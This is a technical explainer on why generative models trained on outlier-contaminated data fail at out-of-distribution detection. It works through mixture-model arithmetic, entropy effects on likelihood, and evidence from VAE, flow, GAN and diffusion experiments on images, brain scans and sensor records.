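# Out-of-distribution detection with generative models trained on contaminated data

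## Generative models, out-of-distribution scores and contaminated data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution from the one a machine-learning model learned. For example, a program that classifies skin moles should flag a picture of a dog instead of returning a confident diagnosis. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the name to 2017 and discusses the task alongside closely related ones, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and outlier detection.

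One family of methods uses a generative model, which learns to produce new samples resembling its training data. Such a model should fit ordinary inputs well and unusual ones badly, so the size of the misfit can be used to flag unusual inputs. The review *Variational Autoencoders for Medical Image Segmentation* describes the standard example, which comes from brain imaging. Researchers train a model on healthy scans only, so it reproduces normal anatomy well but fails on lesions. Subtracting its output from the original scan leaves the lesion visible. This method doesn't require anyone to outline lesions by hand.

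Scans labelled "healthy" may still contain abnormalities. Tobe, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Age, Motion, Medical, and Psychiatric Associations With Incidental Findings in Brain MRI*, reviewed radiologists' reports on the research scans of 4,072 people. Of the adults, 54.9% had at least one incidental finding (something unusual that nobody was looking for), and 7.1% had one that called for referral. Among children the referral figure was 1.6%. *Prevalence of incidental intracranial findings on magnetic resonance imaging* quotes an older pooled estimate that only 2.7% of adults have incidental findings. The estimates probably differ partly because the studies counted different things, since there is no accepted convention for reporting such findings and the 54.9% includes harmless variants. A hospital that files volunteers' scans under "normal" without having a radiologist read them should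 expect a few per cent of the adult scans to show abnormalities it would want a detector to catch.

Sometimes no clean training data exist. *Prediction of Post Traumatic Epilepsy Using MR‐Based Imaging Markers* had no normal scans that matched its patients' scans, so it trained its lesion detector on scans of people with traumatic brain injury, most of which contained lesions. Astronomers face a similar problem. In *Moving Beyond the DRW Model*, Sellam, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model on simulated brightness records of quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies, so that a periodic signal (a possible sign of two black holes in orbit) would stand out against ordinary flickering. They list sensitivity to such signals in the training set among the method's practical limitations. Astronomers could hardly remove the signals from real records before training, because the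 method is meant to find them.

Li, Kang and Kim (2025) write in *Beyond Clean Training Data* that nearly all existing OOD detection methods assume a training set free of outliers, a condition that real applications rarely meet.

### The contamination model

A mixture of two distributions describes such a training set:

P_train = (1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the distribution the builder wants the model to learn, for instance scans of healthy brains, and Q is the distribution of the contaminating samples. The contamination rate ε, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a training sample comes from Q rather than P. P_train is the distribution from which the training samples are actually drawn. With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 samples, about 1,000 come from Q, but no label shows which ones. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula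 with other symbols. Its example is a machine that has begun to wear out, unnoticed, while engineers record its normal operation.

A sample from P is an inlier, and a sample from any other distribution is an outlier, whether it is in the training set or arrives later. Defining both terms by P avoids confusion when the training set is contaminated. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as detecting test samples outside the categories of the training set, and under that definition a lesion that appears in the training set is strictly in-distribution.

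Usage elsewhere varies. Some authors use "anomaly" for a sample from a different process, "outlier" for a rare sample from P and "novelty" for a sample from a new region of a changing P. Ruff and colleagues illustrate this with cats: a dog is an anomaly, a LaPerm (a rare breed) is an outlier, and a newly bred cat is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because the detection methods are essentially the same. The supplement to *Beyond Clean Training Data* does separate anomaly detection from OOD detection, arguing that they rest on different assumptions about the data and that anomaly methods often do worse at OOD detection. The mixture formula applies whether or not these distinctions are made.

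The formula does not restrict Q. Real outliers often cluster, because machines have typical failure modes and patients have known disorders. Ruff and colleagues point out that some well-known older detectors are implicitly based on the assumption that outliers are spread evenly over the input space. The outliers encountered after a detector is deployed may come from the same Q or from a different distribution. In most applications, ε is also unknown.

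Contamination is easy to confuse with measurement noise and label noise. Measurement noise disturbs every sample a little, as grain does in a scan, whereas contamination replaces a few samples and leaves the rest untouched. Label noise means wrong labels among the inlier classes. In a collection of cat and dog photographs, a cat labeled "dog" is still an inlier, and the mistake does not affect a generative model trained without labels. A photograph of a truck would be contamination, whatever its label. Which samples count as contamination depends on the purpose, however. The supplement to *Beyond Clean Training Data* notes that nobody can say which images in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of over a million photographs, are outliers until someone specifies what counts as out-of-distribution.

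Some training methods add outliers on purpose. In Outlier Exposure, the developer collects auxiliary data, such as stock photographs, and presents them to the model as examples from outside P. Because these outliers are labeled, the training procedure can push the model away from them. (*Taylor Outlier Exposure* (Fukuda and Aizawa, 2024) starts from the reverse problem, that auxiliary sets often contain inliers.) The outliers in contaminated data are unlabeled, and a common practice is to train as if the data were clean, which *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2022) calls "Blind" training.

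### How a variational autoencoder learns

The variational autoencoder (VAE) is a convenient first model because it yields both basic OOD scores. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes it as two coupled models, an encoder and a decoder. The input x could be a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which is a list of 784 numbers.

1. The encoder, a neural network, turns the image into a small bell-shaped distribution q(z|x), with one mean and one spread for each of perhaps 20 coordinates.
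2. The algorithm draws a point z from that distribution. This point is the latent code. In practice the algorithm computes it as the mean plus the spread times a random number, which lets the training signal pass back through the random step.
3. The decoder, a second network, turns the code into a distribution over images, p(x|z). The centre of that distribution is the reconstruction.
4. A prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian, fixes how codes should spread out overall. To generate a new image, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it, with no encoder involved.

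Ideally, training would raise the log-likelihood log p(x) of each training image. But p(x) is an integral of p(x|z)p(z) over every possible code, and no efficient way of computing it exists. VAE training therefore maximises a substitute, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

E_q is the average over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(A ‖ B), measures how far distribution A is from distribution B. It is the average of log A − log B over samples from A, and it is zero when A and B are the same and positive otherwise. The difference between log p(x) and the ELBO is exactly KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), the divergence of the encoder's distribution from the true distribution of codes given the image. The ELBO is a lower bound on log p(x) because this divergence is never negative.

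The ELBO's first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the input. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that if the decoder's distribution is Gaussian with variance τ², this term equals −‖x − g(z)‖²/(2τ²), averaged over codes, plus a constant, where g(z) is the decoder's output. Maximising it therefore means reducing squared pixel error. The KL term penalises differences between the encoder's distributions and the prior. Without it, the encoder could shrink these distributions to single points, and the VAE would become an ordinary autoencoder.

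Maximising likelihood also has a second reading, which matters a great deal once the data are contaminated. Write p_θ for the model's distribution, with θ for the network weights, and compare it with the distribution of the training data:

KL(P_train ‖ p_θ) = E_train[log P_train(x)] − E_train[log p_θ(x)]

The first average does not depend on θ, so raising the average log-likelihood of the training data is equivalent to lowering the KL divergence from the training data to the model. Maximising the ELBO does this indirectly, by minimising an upper bound on that divergence. The target is P_train, including its outliers, and P does not appear in the objective. In this direction, the divergence averages over training samples, so the model is penalised very heavily for giving almost no probability to one of them. Kingma and Welling note that it is penalised only slightly for placing probability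 where there is no data.

### Flows, GANs and diffusion models

A normalizing flow is a stack of invertible layers that turns Gaussian noise into data of the same dimension. Because the layers are invertible, one can recover the noise vector behind any input and calculate the input's exact probability density, correcting for how much the layers stretch or squeeze space. Training maximises that density directly. Sellam and colleagues used a continuous version with a different training rule, flow matching. The network receives a blend of a noise vector x₀ and a training sample x₁, and is trained with a squared-error loss to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the sample.

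A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random codes into samples, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those samples from training data. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as training data. A GAN assigns no likelihood to an input, so detectors often search for the code whose output is closest to the test image, then measure the difference between the two images.

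A diffusion model is trained by adding random noise of varying strength to the training samples and teaching a network to predict that noise. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. To find defects, one can add some noise to a test image and have the model remove it, hoping the defect will not come back. *RDDPM* (2025) shows this approach failing on example images from MVTec, a standard collection of industrial product photographs, after training on data that was 20% contaminated.

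The standard versions of these models all learn from an average over the training set that gives each outlier the same weight as each inlier.

### Two basic scores

An OOD score is a number computed for each input, where a higher value means the input looks more out-of-distribution. A detector labels an input OOD if its score exceeds a threshold.

The negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), is high when the model assigns an input low likelihood. A flow computes it exactly. For a VAE, it is usually replaced by −ELBO(x), which is an upper bound. Reconstruction error is the distance between an input x and its reconstruction x̂, typically ‖x − x̂‖². A practical advantage of this score is that it can be computed for each pixel, giving a map of where the anomaly is.

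The reconstruction probability lies between these two. It is the average of log p(x|z) over the encoder's codes, which is the first term of the ELBO. According to Ruff and colleagues, it has tended to do better in experiments with VAEs than a likelihood estimate that draws codes from the prior. *Deep Quantile Regression for Uncertainty Estimation in Unsupervised and Supervised Lesion Detection* recommends the reconstruction probability because it takes the predicted variance of each pixel into account, so a user can set thresholds by statistical rules instead of by eye.

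Likelihood can mislead even when the training data are clean. Flows often assign high likelihood to anomalous images, so researchers have proposed various corrected scores. Contamination causes a separate problem because outliers in the training set shift the model towards them. *VSCOUT* (2026) describes how VAEs then partly reconstruct the outliers, which causes the detector to miss them.

### Measuring detection and generation

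The usual metric for a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of inliers falsely flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random inlier.

Suppose three inliers score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two outliers score 0.5 and 0.9. That makes six pairs of one outlier and one inlier. The outlier at 0.9 scores higher than all three inliers, and the outlier at 0.5 scores higher than two of them. The outlier therefore has the higher score in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 83%. (A tie would count as half a pair.) Guessing gives 50%, and a value well below 50% means that the detector tends to score inliers higher than outliers.

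In *Robust Variational Autoencoder*, Akrami, Joshi and colleagues (2019) trained a VAE on brain scans after adding artificial lesions to 10% of the data, then used reconstruction error to detect lesion pixels. The AUROC was 20%, meaning that a healthy pixel had a higher reconstruction error than a lesion pixel in four out of five comparisons. Their modified VAE reached 85%. The exact figures deserve little weight because the test set came from only 12 people and the lesions were bright synthetic blobs. There is also no result for the ordinary VAE trained on clean scans, so we can't tell how much of the failure contamination caused.

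AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, so it does not supply a threshold. It also stays the same whether outliers make up half of the inputs or one in a thousand, although the number of false alarms per detected outlier differs greatly between the two cases. Measuring it requires a test set with correct labels, and commonly used test sets can lack them. Researchers often use Places, a collection of scene photographs, as the outlier set for models trained on ImageNet-1k, but an audit cited in the supplement to *Beyond Clean Training Data* found that 59.5% of the supposed outliers were inliers.

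For the quality of generated images the common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). One feeds real and generated images through a pretrained image classifier, takes the internal features that it computes for each, and summarises each set of features by its mean m and covariance matrix C. Then

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

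When the training data are contaminated, FID depends heavily on which real images the generated ones are compared with. A model that faithfully generates outliers can get a good (low) FID against a sample of the contaminated training set, and the problem shows up only in a comparison with clean inliers. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) reports results for generators trained on handwritten digits contaminated with characters from other alphabets. A flow-based model had an FID of 564.2 with ordinary training and 125.0 with a criterion that reweights the data towards the clean distribution. The reweighting requires an audit of part of the training data, which many users will not have. A better FID also does not guarantee a better detector, because FID measures only what the model generates, while AUROC measures how well it ranks the inputs it receives.

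## Why a model trained on a mixture produces outliers and fails to flag them

Maximum-likelihood training moves a model towards P_train, including its outliers. A larger network, a longer training run or more data from the same source only brings the model closer to this mixture. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* compares this with early research on ancient DNA, where modern human DNA contaminated the remains during excavation and laboratory work and biased the results towards the ancestry of its source. Analysing more remains contaminated in the same way would have reproduced the bias more precisely.

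### What a perfect model learns

Suppose training succeeds completely, so that the model's distribution p_θ equals P_train. A fraction ε of the images it generates are then outliers.

The model's density at any input is the mixture's, (1 − ε)P(x) + εQ(x). For an outlier that looks nothing like the inliers, P(x) is practically zero and only the second term is left:

log p_θ(x) ≈ log ε + log Q(x)

A model trained only on outliers would give an outlier x a log-likelihood of log Q(x). The contaminated model's log-likelihood is lower by only log(1/ε), where ε is the fraction of training samples that are outliers. With natural logarithms, this difference is 2.3 at 10% contamination, 4.6 at 1%, and still only 13.8 at one outlier per million samples. A perfect model of clean data would give x a density of practically zero, so its log-likelihood would fall towards minus infinity.

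*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) reports that nearly 70% of 57 datasets in the benchmark collection ADBench have fewer than 10% anomalies, with a median of 5%. If a model were trained on such a dataset without removing the anomalies, the typical deduction from their log-likelihood would be 3 nats.

### When outliers rank as more normal than inliers

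Whether 3 nats is a lot depends on how much log-likelihoods differ for other reasons. The main one is entropy, H(Q) = −E_Q[log Q(x)], which is high when a distribution spreads over many varied, detailed images and low when its images are simple and alike. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood of outliers into two parts:

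E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − H(Q)

The KL term lowers the likelihood of outliers that differ from what the model learned. The entropy term does not depend on the model and favours simple images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem used this to explain why models trained on clean data often give simple outliers high likelihoods. But they noted that if P and Q do not overlap, the KL term for a perfect model of P is infinite, and no difference in entropy could make up for it. Nobody observes this in practice, so they concluded that poor model fit may be part of the explanation.

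With contaminated data the difficulty disappears. The mixture's density is at least εQ(x) everywhere, so KL(Q ‖ P_train) can never exceed log(1/ε), however strange the outliers look. If P and Q do not overlap, the two averages are:

- outliers: −H(Q) − log(1/ε)
- inliers: −H(P) − log(1/(1 − ε))

Outliers therefore get a higher average log-likelihood than inliers whenever H(P) − H(Q) exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε). At small contamination rates, this threshold is close to log(1/ε). At 10% contamination, the two values are 2.2 and 2.3 nats.

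Entropy can differ far more than that between image collections. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and another on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The CIFAR-10 model averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images, and the SVHN model averaged 2.057 on new SVHN images. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and one bit is 0.693 nats, so the average log-likelihoods are about −7,376 nats for CIFAR-10 and −4,380 for SVHN.

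If these two models stand in for P and Q, and the mixture contains 10% house numbers, the average log-likelihood of a photograph drops by 0.1 nats, to about −7,376, and that of a house number drops by 2.3 nats, to −4,382. The average house number therefore ranks as more normal by nearly 3,000 nats. To cancel that difference, the contamination rate would have to be around one in 10^1301. Bits per dimension measure entropy plus the model's misfit, so the true entropy gap may be quite different, but it would have to be more than a thousand times smaller to change the conclusion.

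These are averages, but a detector has to rank individual images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability that a random outlier has a higher log-likelihood than a random inlier. If the outlier's log-likelihood is higher by μ on average, and the difference has variance σ², this probability is at least 1 − σ²/μ². Suppose log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 500 nats within each collection. Then σ² is 500,000, the probability is at least 94%, and the AUROC is at most 6%.

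Contamination causes only part of this problem. Nalisnick and colleagues' model, trained on clean CIFAR-10 data, scored house numbers at 2.389 bits per dimension, a higher likelihood than it gave CIFAR-10 photographs. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC below 10% for flows on this pair. The detector therefore already failed without house numbers in the training set, and adding them could raise their likelihood by about another 700 nats.

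The damage is clearer when inliers and outliers are equally complex, as healthy scans and scans with a small lesion might be. If the two distributions do not overlap, a perfect model trained only on inliers separates them completely. If 10% of the training data are outliers, a perfect model's average log-likelihood is only 2.2 nats higher for inliers than for outliers. If log-likelihoods are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 500 nats in each group, the AUROC is then 50.1%.

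Some detectors still work when the training data is contaminated. If house numbers are the inliers and photographs are the contamination, the average photograph scores about 3,000 nats lower than the average house number. But the detector flags photographs because they are complicated, and it would miss any outlier that was in the training set and as simple as a house number.

Correcting for entropy does not recover the information lost to contamination. A likelihood-ratio score subtracts the log-likelihood under a second, reference model, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that H(Q) then cancels on average. This leaves KL(Q ‖ reference) − KL(Q ‖ p_θ), and contamination caps the second term at log(1/ε). If the reference model fits inliers and outliers equally well, the average gap between their scores is again 2.2 nats at 10% contamination. Kim and Yoon instead add noise to each test image,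 using more noise the less the image resembles a stored bank of training images. Their analysis assumes clean training data. If the data were contaminated, the bank would contain outliers, so a similar outlier at test time would closely match a stored image and receive little noise.

The size of the entropy gap also depends on how the data are represented. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) studied how invertible transformations of the data change densities, and concluded that using densities to find anomalies rests on strong, unstated assumptions. Such a transformation can change which inputs have the highest density, but it does not change KL divergences, so the cap of log(1/ε) applies in every representation.

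### Models too simple to fit both parts

No real network matches P_train exactly, but a simple model trained by maximum likelihood on contaminated data still tends to compromise between the inliers and the outliers instead of fitting only the inliers. Simplifying the model has helped on clean data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a Gaussian model whose OOD detection steadily improved as its covariance was made cruder, although its fit to the inliers got worse.

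*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) gives a small example. The data form two equal-sized clusters around −1 and +1, each with a variance of 0.01, and the model is a single Gaussian. The maximum-likelihood fit has mean 0 and variance of about 1. Its density is highest at 0, where there are practically no data, since 0 is ten cluster standard deviations from either cluster's centre.

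Both clusters in that example are inliers, but the same arithmetic applies when one is contamination. Suppose 90% of the data are inliers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 10% are outliers with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The best-fitting single Gaussian has the mean and variance of the whole dataset, which are 1 and 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 10. The table gives the log-density, in nats, at four points.

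| Point | Gaussian fitted to clean data | Gaussian fitted to contaminated data | Perfect model of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (centre of the inliers) | −0.9 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| −2 (a less typical inlier) | −2.9 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| 3 (between the groups) | −5.4 | −2.3 | −5.5 |
| 10 (centre of the outliers) | −50.9 | −6.1 | −3.2 |

Contamination cuts the log-density gap between the two centres from 50 nats to 4. The stretched Gaussian also assigns higher density to the nearly empty region around 3 than to the inlier at −2, which the perfect mixture model does not do. Akrami and colleagues drew a similar picture, with a tall cluster of normal samples and a short one of outliers, to motivate their robust VAE.

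In a VAE, the KL term can produce the same compromise among the latent codes. *Novelty Detection via Robust Variational Autoencoding* (Lai, Zou and Lerman, 2020) analyses a simplified case in which inlier and outlier codes form two Gaussian clusters a fixed distance apart, both with the same covariance as the prior. Minimising the KL divergence puts the centre of the prior at the weighted average of the two cluster means. If five-sixths of the data are inliers and the clusters are six units apart, the inlier cluster is one unit from the centre and the outlier cluster is five. The analysis leaves out reconstruction, which affects where a real encoder puts its codes.

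### Squared error and reconstruction

The Gaussian stretches because its log-density contains a squared distance. The gradient of the loss ½(x − m)² with respect to the model's prediction m is m − x, so a sample's pull on the prediction grows in proportion to its distance, without limit. Nine measurements of 0 and one of 100 have a mean of 10, and changing the last measurement to 1,000 moves the mean to 100.

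A VAE with a Gaussian decoder applies the same squared-error loss to every pixel. If images have 784 pixels and, partway through training, the model's output is off by 0.1 per pixel for inliers and 0.5 for outliers, the squared error is 7.84 for an inlier and 196 for an outlier. With 10% contamination, the outliers account for about 74% of the total loss. Their gradients at the decoder's output are five times as long as the inliers', so they contribute more than a third of the summed gradient length despite being a tenth of the samples. The limited range of pixel values caps the influence of any one image, but the cap is high enough for outliers to affect training substantially.

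The model can reduce this loss by learning to reconstruct the outliers, and the KL penalty for doing so is small. Suppose the encoder sends them to a region of the latent space that holds a tenth of the prior's probability. The KL term is then at least log 10 = 2.3 nats per outlier, the same log(1/ε) as before. With a decoder variance of 1, reducing an outlier's squared error from 196 to 7.84 lowers its reconstruction loss by 94 nats.

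Akrami and colleagues observed this with MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They replaced 10% of the images with random noise and trained an ordinary VAE with only two latent coordinates. The VAE encoded the noise images and reproduced them as noise. The noise images also badly disturbed the arrangement of the digits in the latent space. A robust version of the model turned the same noise images into something like digits, which would produce a large reconstruction error that a detector could use to flag them.

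Diffusion models are usually trained with squared error too. *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising* (2026) reports an FID of 93.0 for standard training on CIFAR-10 with 30% contamination, and 77.5 for training with a loss that limits each sample's influence. The choice of loss evidently affects the quality of generated images, but the comparison does not measure detection.

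The shape of the outlier distribution also affects how well detection withstands contamination. In *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* (2026), Donné, Davis and colleagues trained autoencoders on sensor records from server machines and raised the contamination rate in steps. Detection hardly changed on some machines and deteriorated quickly on others. It tended to deteriorate faster where the anomalies were more scattered, with a correlation of 0.40 between clustering and resistance to contamination.

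This result seems to conflict with the entropy argument, which predicts that tightly clustered outliers should be the hardest to flag because they have low entropy. One possible reason is that Donné and colleagues raised the contamination rate by removing normal samples while keeping the anomalies. An autoencoder may already have learned a compact cluster of anomalies at the lowest rate, leaving little detection performance to lose. The researchers suggest instead that scattered anomalies distort more of what the model learns as normal. The correlation accounts for only 16% of the variation between machines, so neither explanation has much support yet.

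### Five per cent masked faces

A model sometimes generates far more outliers than its training set contains. In *Robust Vector Quantized-Variational Autoencoder*, Lai, Zou and Lerman (2022) trained several models on 10,000 photographs of unmasked faces, adding enough masked faces to reach contamination rates from 5% to 30%. One model was a VQ-VAE, a relative of the VAE that replaces each part of the latent code with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook. A second network then learns which entries occur together and generates new combinations. Lai and colleagues used a separately trained classifier to count the unmasked faces among those generated.

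| Masked faces in the training set | Unmasked faces generated by the GAN | Unmasked faces generated by the VQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.7% | 48.7% |
| 10% | 89.8% | 14.1% |
| 15% | 84.6% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 69.1% | 0.2% |

The GAN came close to the perfect model, reproducing the contamination rate to within about a percentage point. But the VQ-VAE, trained on a set with 5% masked faces, generated more masked faces than unmasked ones. Its FID, measured against unmasked faces, rose from 42.7 without contamination to 100.8. The effect was milder on a second dataset, where the outliers were bedroom images with black rectangles pasted over them. At 5% contamination, a third of the VQ-VAE's images were outliers.

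The mixture argument doesn't explain this excess, since a model that had learned P_train would generate 5% masked faces. The fitting must have amplified them, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the codebook from that of the network that generates its entries. It also doesn't show that all VAEs behave this way. Lai and colleagues trained a plain VAE at 5% contamination too, and it produced blurry images with only a few masked faces, but they showed only ten samples, too few to tell a rate of 5% from 15%. Their remedy, a separate codebook for outliers, kept the share of unmasked faces above 90% at every contamination rate they tried.

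### The mixture does not identify the inliers

A training method cannot recover P from the mixture alone, because the data do not determine P. For example, a training set with 90% unmasked and 10% masked faces fits three descriptions equally well: "unmasked faces with 10% contamination", "masked faces with 90% contamination", and "faces" with no contamination. More images from the same mixture would not favour any of these.

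Even knowing Q exactly would not settle the matter, as *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) shows with an explicit construction. Choose a number δ smaller than ε and move that share of the outliers into the inlier distribution:

P′ = ((1 − ε)P + δQ) / (1 − ε + δ)

Mixing P′ with Q at a contamination rate of ε − δ gives exactly the same P_train. Suppose ε is 10% and δ is 4%. Someone who believes that 10% of the scans are outliers and that healthy brains never have lesions predicts the same data as someone who believes that 6% are outliers and that about 4% of healthy brains have harmless lesions.

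Statisticians rule out such alternatives by assuming irreducibility, which means that P does not itself contain any share of Q. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) explains that the contamination rate then equals the largest share of Q that P_train could contain, which is the smallest value of P_train(x)/Q(x) over all inputs Q can produce. Calculating it requires a separate sample from Q, which someone with only an unlabelled, contaminated training set does not have.

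Every remedy therefore has to add something that the mixture does not supply, most often the assumption that outliers are few. Lai and colleagues' 2020 method requires inliers to be the majority and by default assumes that they make up five-sixths of the data. Assuming that outliers are few often seems reasonable, judging by the ADBench figures, but Donné and colleagues list an earlier study of machine wear in which 63% to 76% of the training samples came from degraded machines.

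Even when outliers are a small share of the training data, the training method needs a way to identify them. Trimming, which leaves the highest-loss samples out of each training step, relies on outliers having high loss. It would fail on house numbers mixed into CIFAR-10 photographs, because the house numbers have lower loss than the photographs. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that an autoencoder's individual losses may not separate inliers from anomalies after contaminated training. The paper instead examines how samples behave over the course of training, and finds that most anomalies lie in sparse regions of the space of these training histories.

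Other methods assume that the model learns outliers late. Most samples are inliers, so early updates should mainly improve the model's fit to them, a tendency known as the inlier-memorization effect or inlier priority. Patra and Ben Taieb object that this depends on a low proportion of anomalies, which is hard to guarantee when nobody knows which samples are anomalous. The assumption can also fail for simple outliers, such as images of house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model on clean CIFAR-10 data and found that these images had higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images throughout training, so a likelihood score would not have picked them out even early on.

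One can also assume that outliers have a different latent structure from inliers. Lai and colleagues' 2020 method models inlier codes as lying close to a low-dimensional surface and outlier codes as spreading in every direction. This assumption suits varied outliers better than it suits masked faces, which resemble one another about as much as unmasked faces do.

The missing information can instead come from people, as in the audit that *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* requires, or from other models. Patra and Ben Taieb leave the contaminated model unchanged and adjust its scores at test time, using evidence from a second source such as CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They prove that the adjusted density is closer to P only if the evidence favours inliers strongly enough on average. Checking that condition directly would require a sample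 of known inliers.

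## Measuring how much of the failure is due to contamination

A detector trained on contaminated data may perform badly for reasons that have little to do with contamination, because likelihood-based scores often fail on clean data too. In that case, cleaning the training set would help only a little. The clean baseline, which is the AUROC that the same model and detector reach after training on inliers only, separates the two causes:

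100% − A = (100% − A_clean) + (A_clean − A)

A is the AUROC after training on the contaminated data, and A_clean is the AUROC after training on clean data. The first bracket is the shortfall that would remain with clean data, and the second is the loss due to contamination. If some outliers look exactly like inliers, no detector can reach 100%, so part of the first bracket may be unavoidable.

### Likelihood failures on clean data

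Flagging inputs that have low density under a model goes back at least to 1994. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that this could fail badly with deep generative models. One of their examples was house numbers scored by a CIFAR-10 model. In another, they trained a Glow flow on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. New clothing pictures averaged 2.958 bits per dimension and MNIST digits averaged 1.833, so the average log-likelihood was about 610 nats higher for digits than for clothing. A few odd images could not explain this, because histograms showed that the whole distribution of digit scores had shifted towards high likelihood.

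VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that generates an image one pixel at a time, showed the same pattern. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference. The failure depends on which dataset provides the inliers. A flow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihood than house numbers.

For VAEs, the clean baseline also depends on the decoder's noise model, which is the type of distribution it assigns to each pixel. *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders* (Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga, 2019) compared a Gaussian decoder with a Bernoulli decoder, which treats a pixel's brightness as the probability that the pixel is white. With clothing as inliers and digits as outliers, the AUROC was 46% for the Bernoulli decoder and 98% for the Gaussian. With digits as inliers and handwritten letters as outliers, the Bernoulli decoder did better,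 at 99% against 78%. Neither worked with CIFAR-10 as inliers and house numbers as outliers (59% for the Bernoulli and 25% for the Gaussian). A clean baseline from another paper is therefore of little use unless the decoder's noise model matches.

### Competing explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the failure to simple image statistics. Suppose that inliers and outliers have the same average image, and approximate the model's log-likelihood around that average by a quadratic. Then

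E_Q[log p_θ(x)] − E_P[log p_θ(x)] ≈ ½ Tr(K(Σ_Q − Σ_P))

where Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of the outliers and inliers, and K is the matrix of second derivatives of log p_θ at the average image. Near a peak of the density, K is negative. If the outliers also vary less than the inliers, the right-hand side is positive and the outliers get the higher likelihood.

Images of house numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs. Their pixel variances, summed over the image, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. If the explanation is right, reducing an image's contrast should also raise its likelihood, and it did when the researchers moved pixel values towards mid-grey. They call the approximation crude, and their detailed calculation covers only flows that stretch space by the same factor everywhere.

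Another explanation is typicality. In high dimensions, the inputs with the highest density can be ones that the model almost never generates. For example, a standard Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, is densest at zero, where the log-density is 1,536 nats above the average for its own samples. But samples practically never fall near zero, because their squared length is almost always close to 3,072. Most samples belong to the typical set, where the negative log-likelihood is close to the distribution's entropy. A typicality test therefore flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low.

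Researchers disagree about how well typicality methods work. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, cite good benchmark results for a related score, the length of the log-likelihood's gradient with respect to the input, but acknowledge theoretical criticism of the typical-set idea. Osada (2023), in *Out of Distribution Detection With Reconstruction Error and Typicality Based Penalty*, judged that typicality methods had not performed satisfactorily. A test based only on likelihood cannot detect outliers whose likelihoods fall in the same range as the inliers'.

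A third group of researchers blames errors in the fitted model. Viviers and colleagues describe one possible source of error in flows, whose architecture favours correlations between neighbouring pixels over image content. In *Forte*, Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) suspect that detectors fail partly because they model pixels. Their method instead compares images using features from large pretrained networks, including CLIP. One of its measures counts a test image as familiar if it lies as close to any reference image as that reference image's own nearest neighbours do. Contamination could damage this measure too, because an isolated outlier among the reference images has distant neighbours, so a large region around it would count as familiar.

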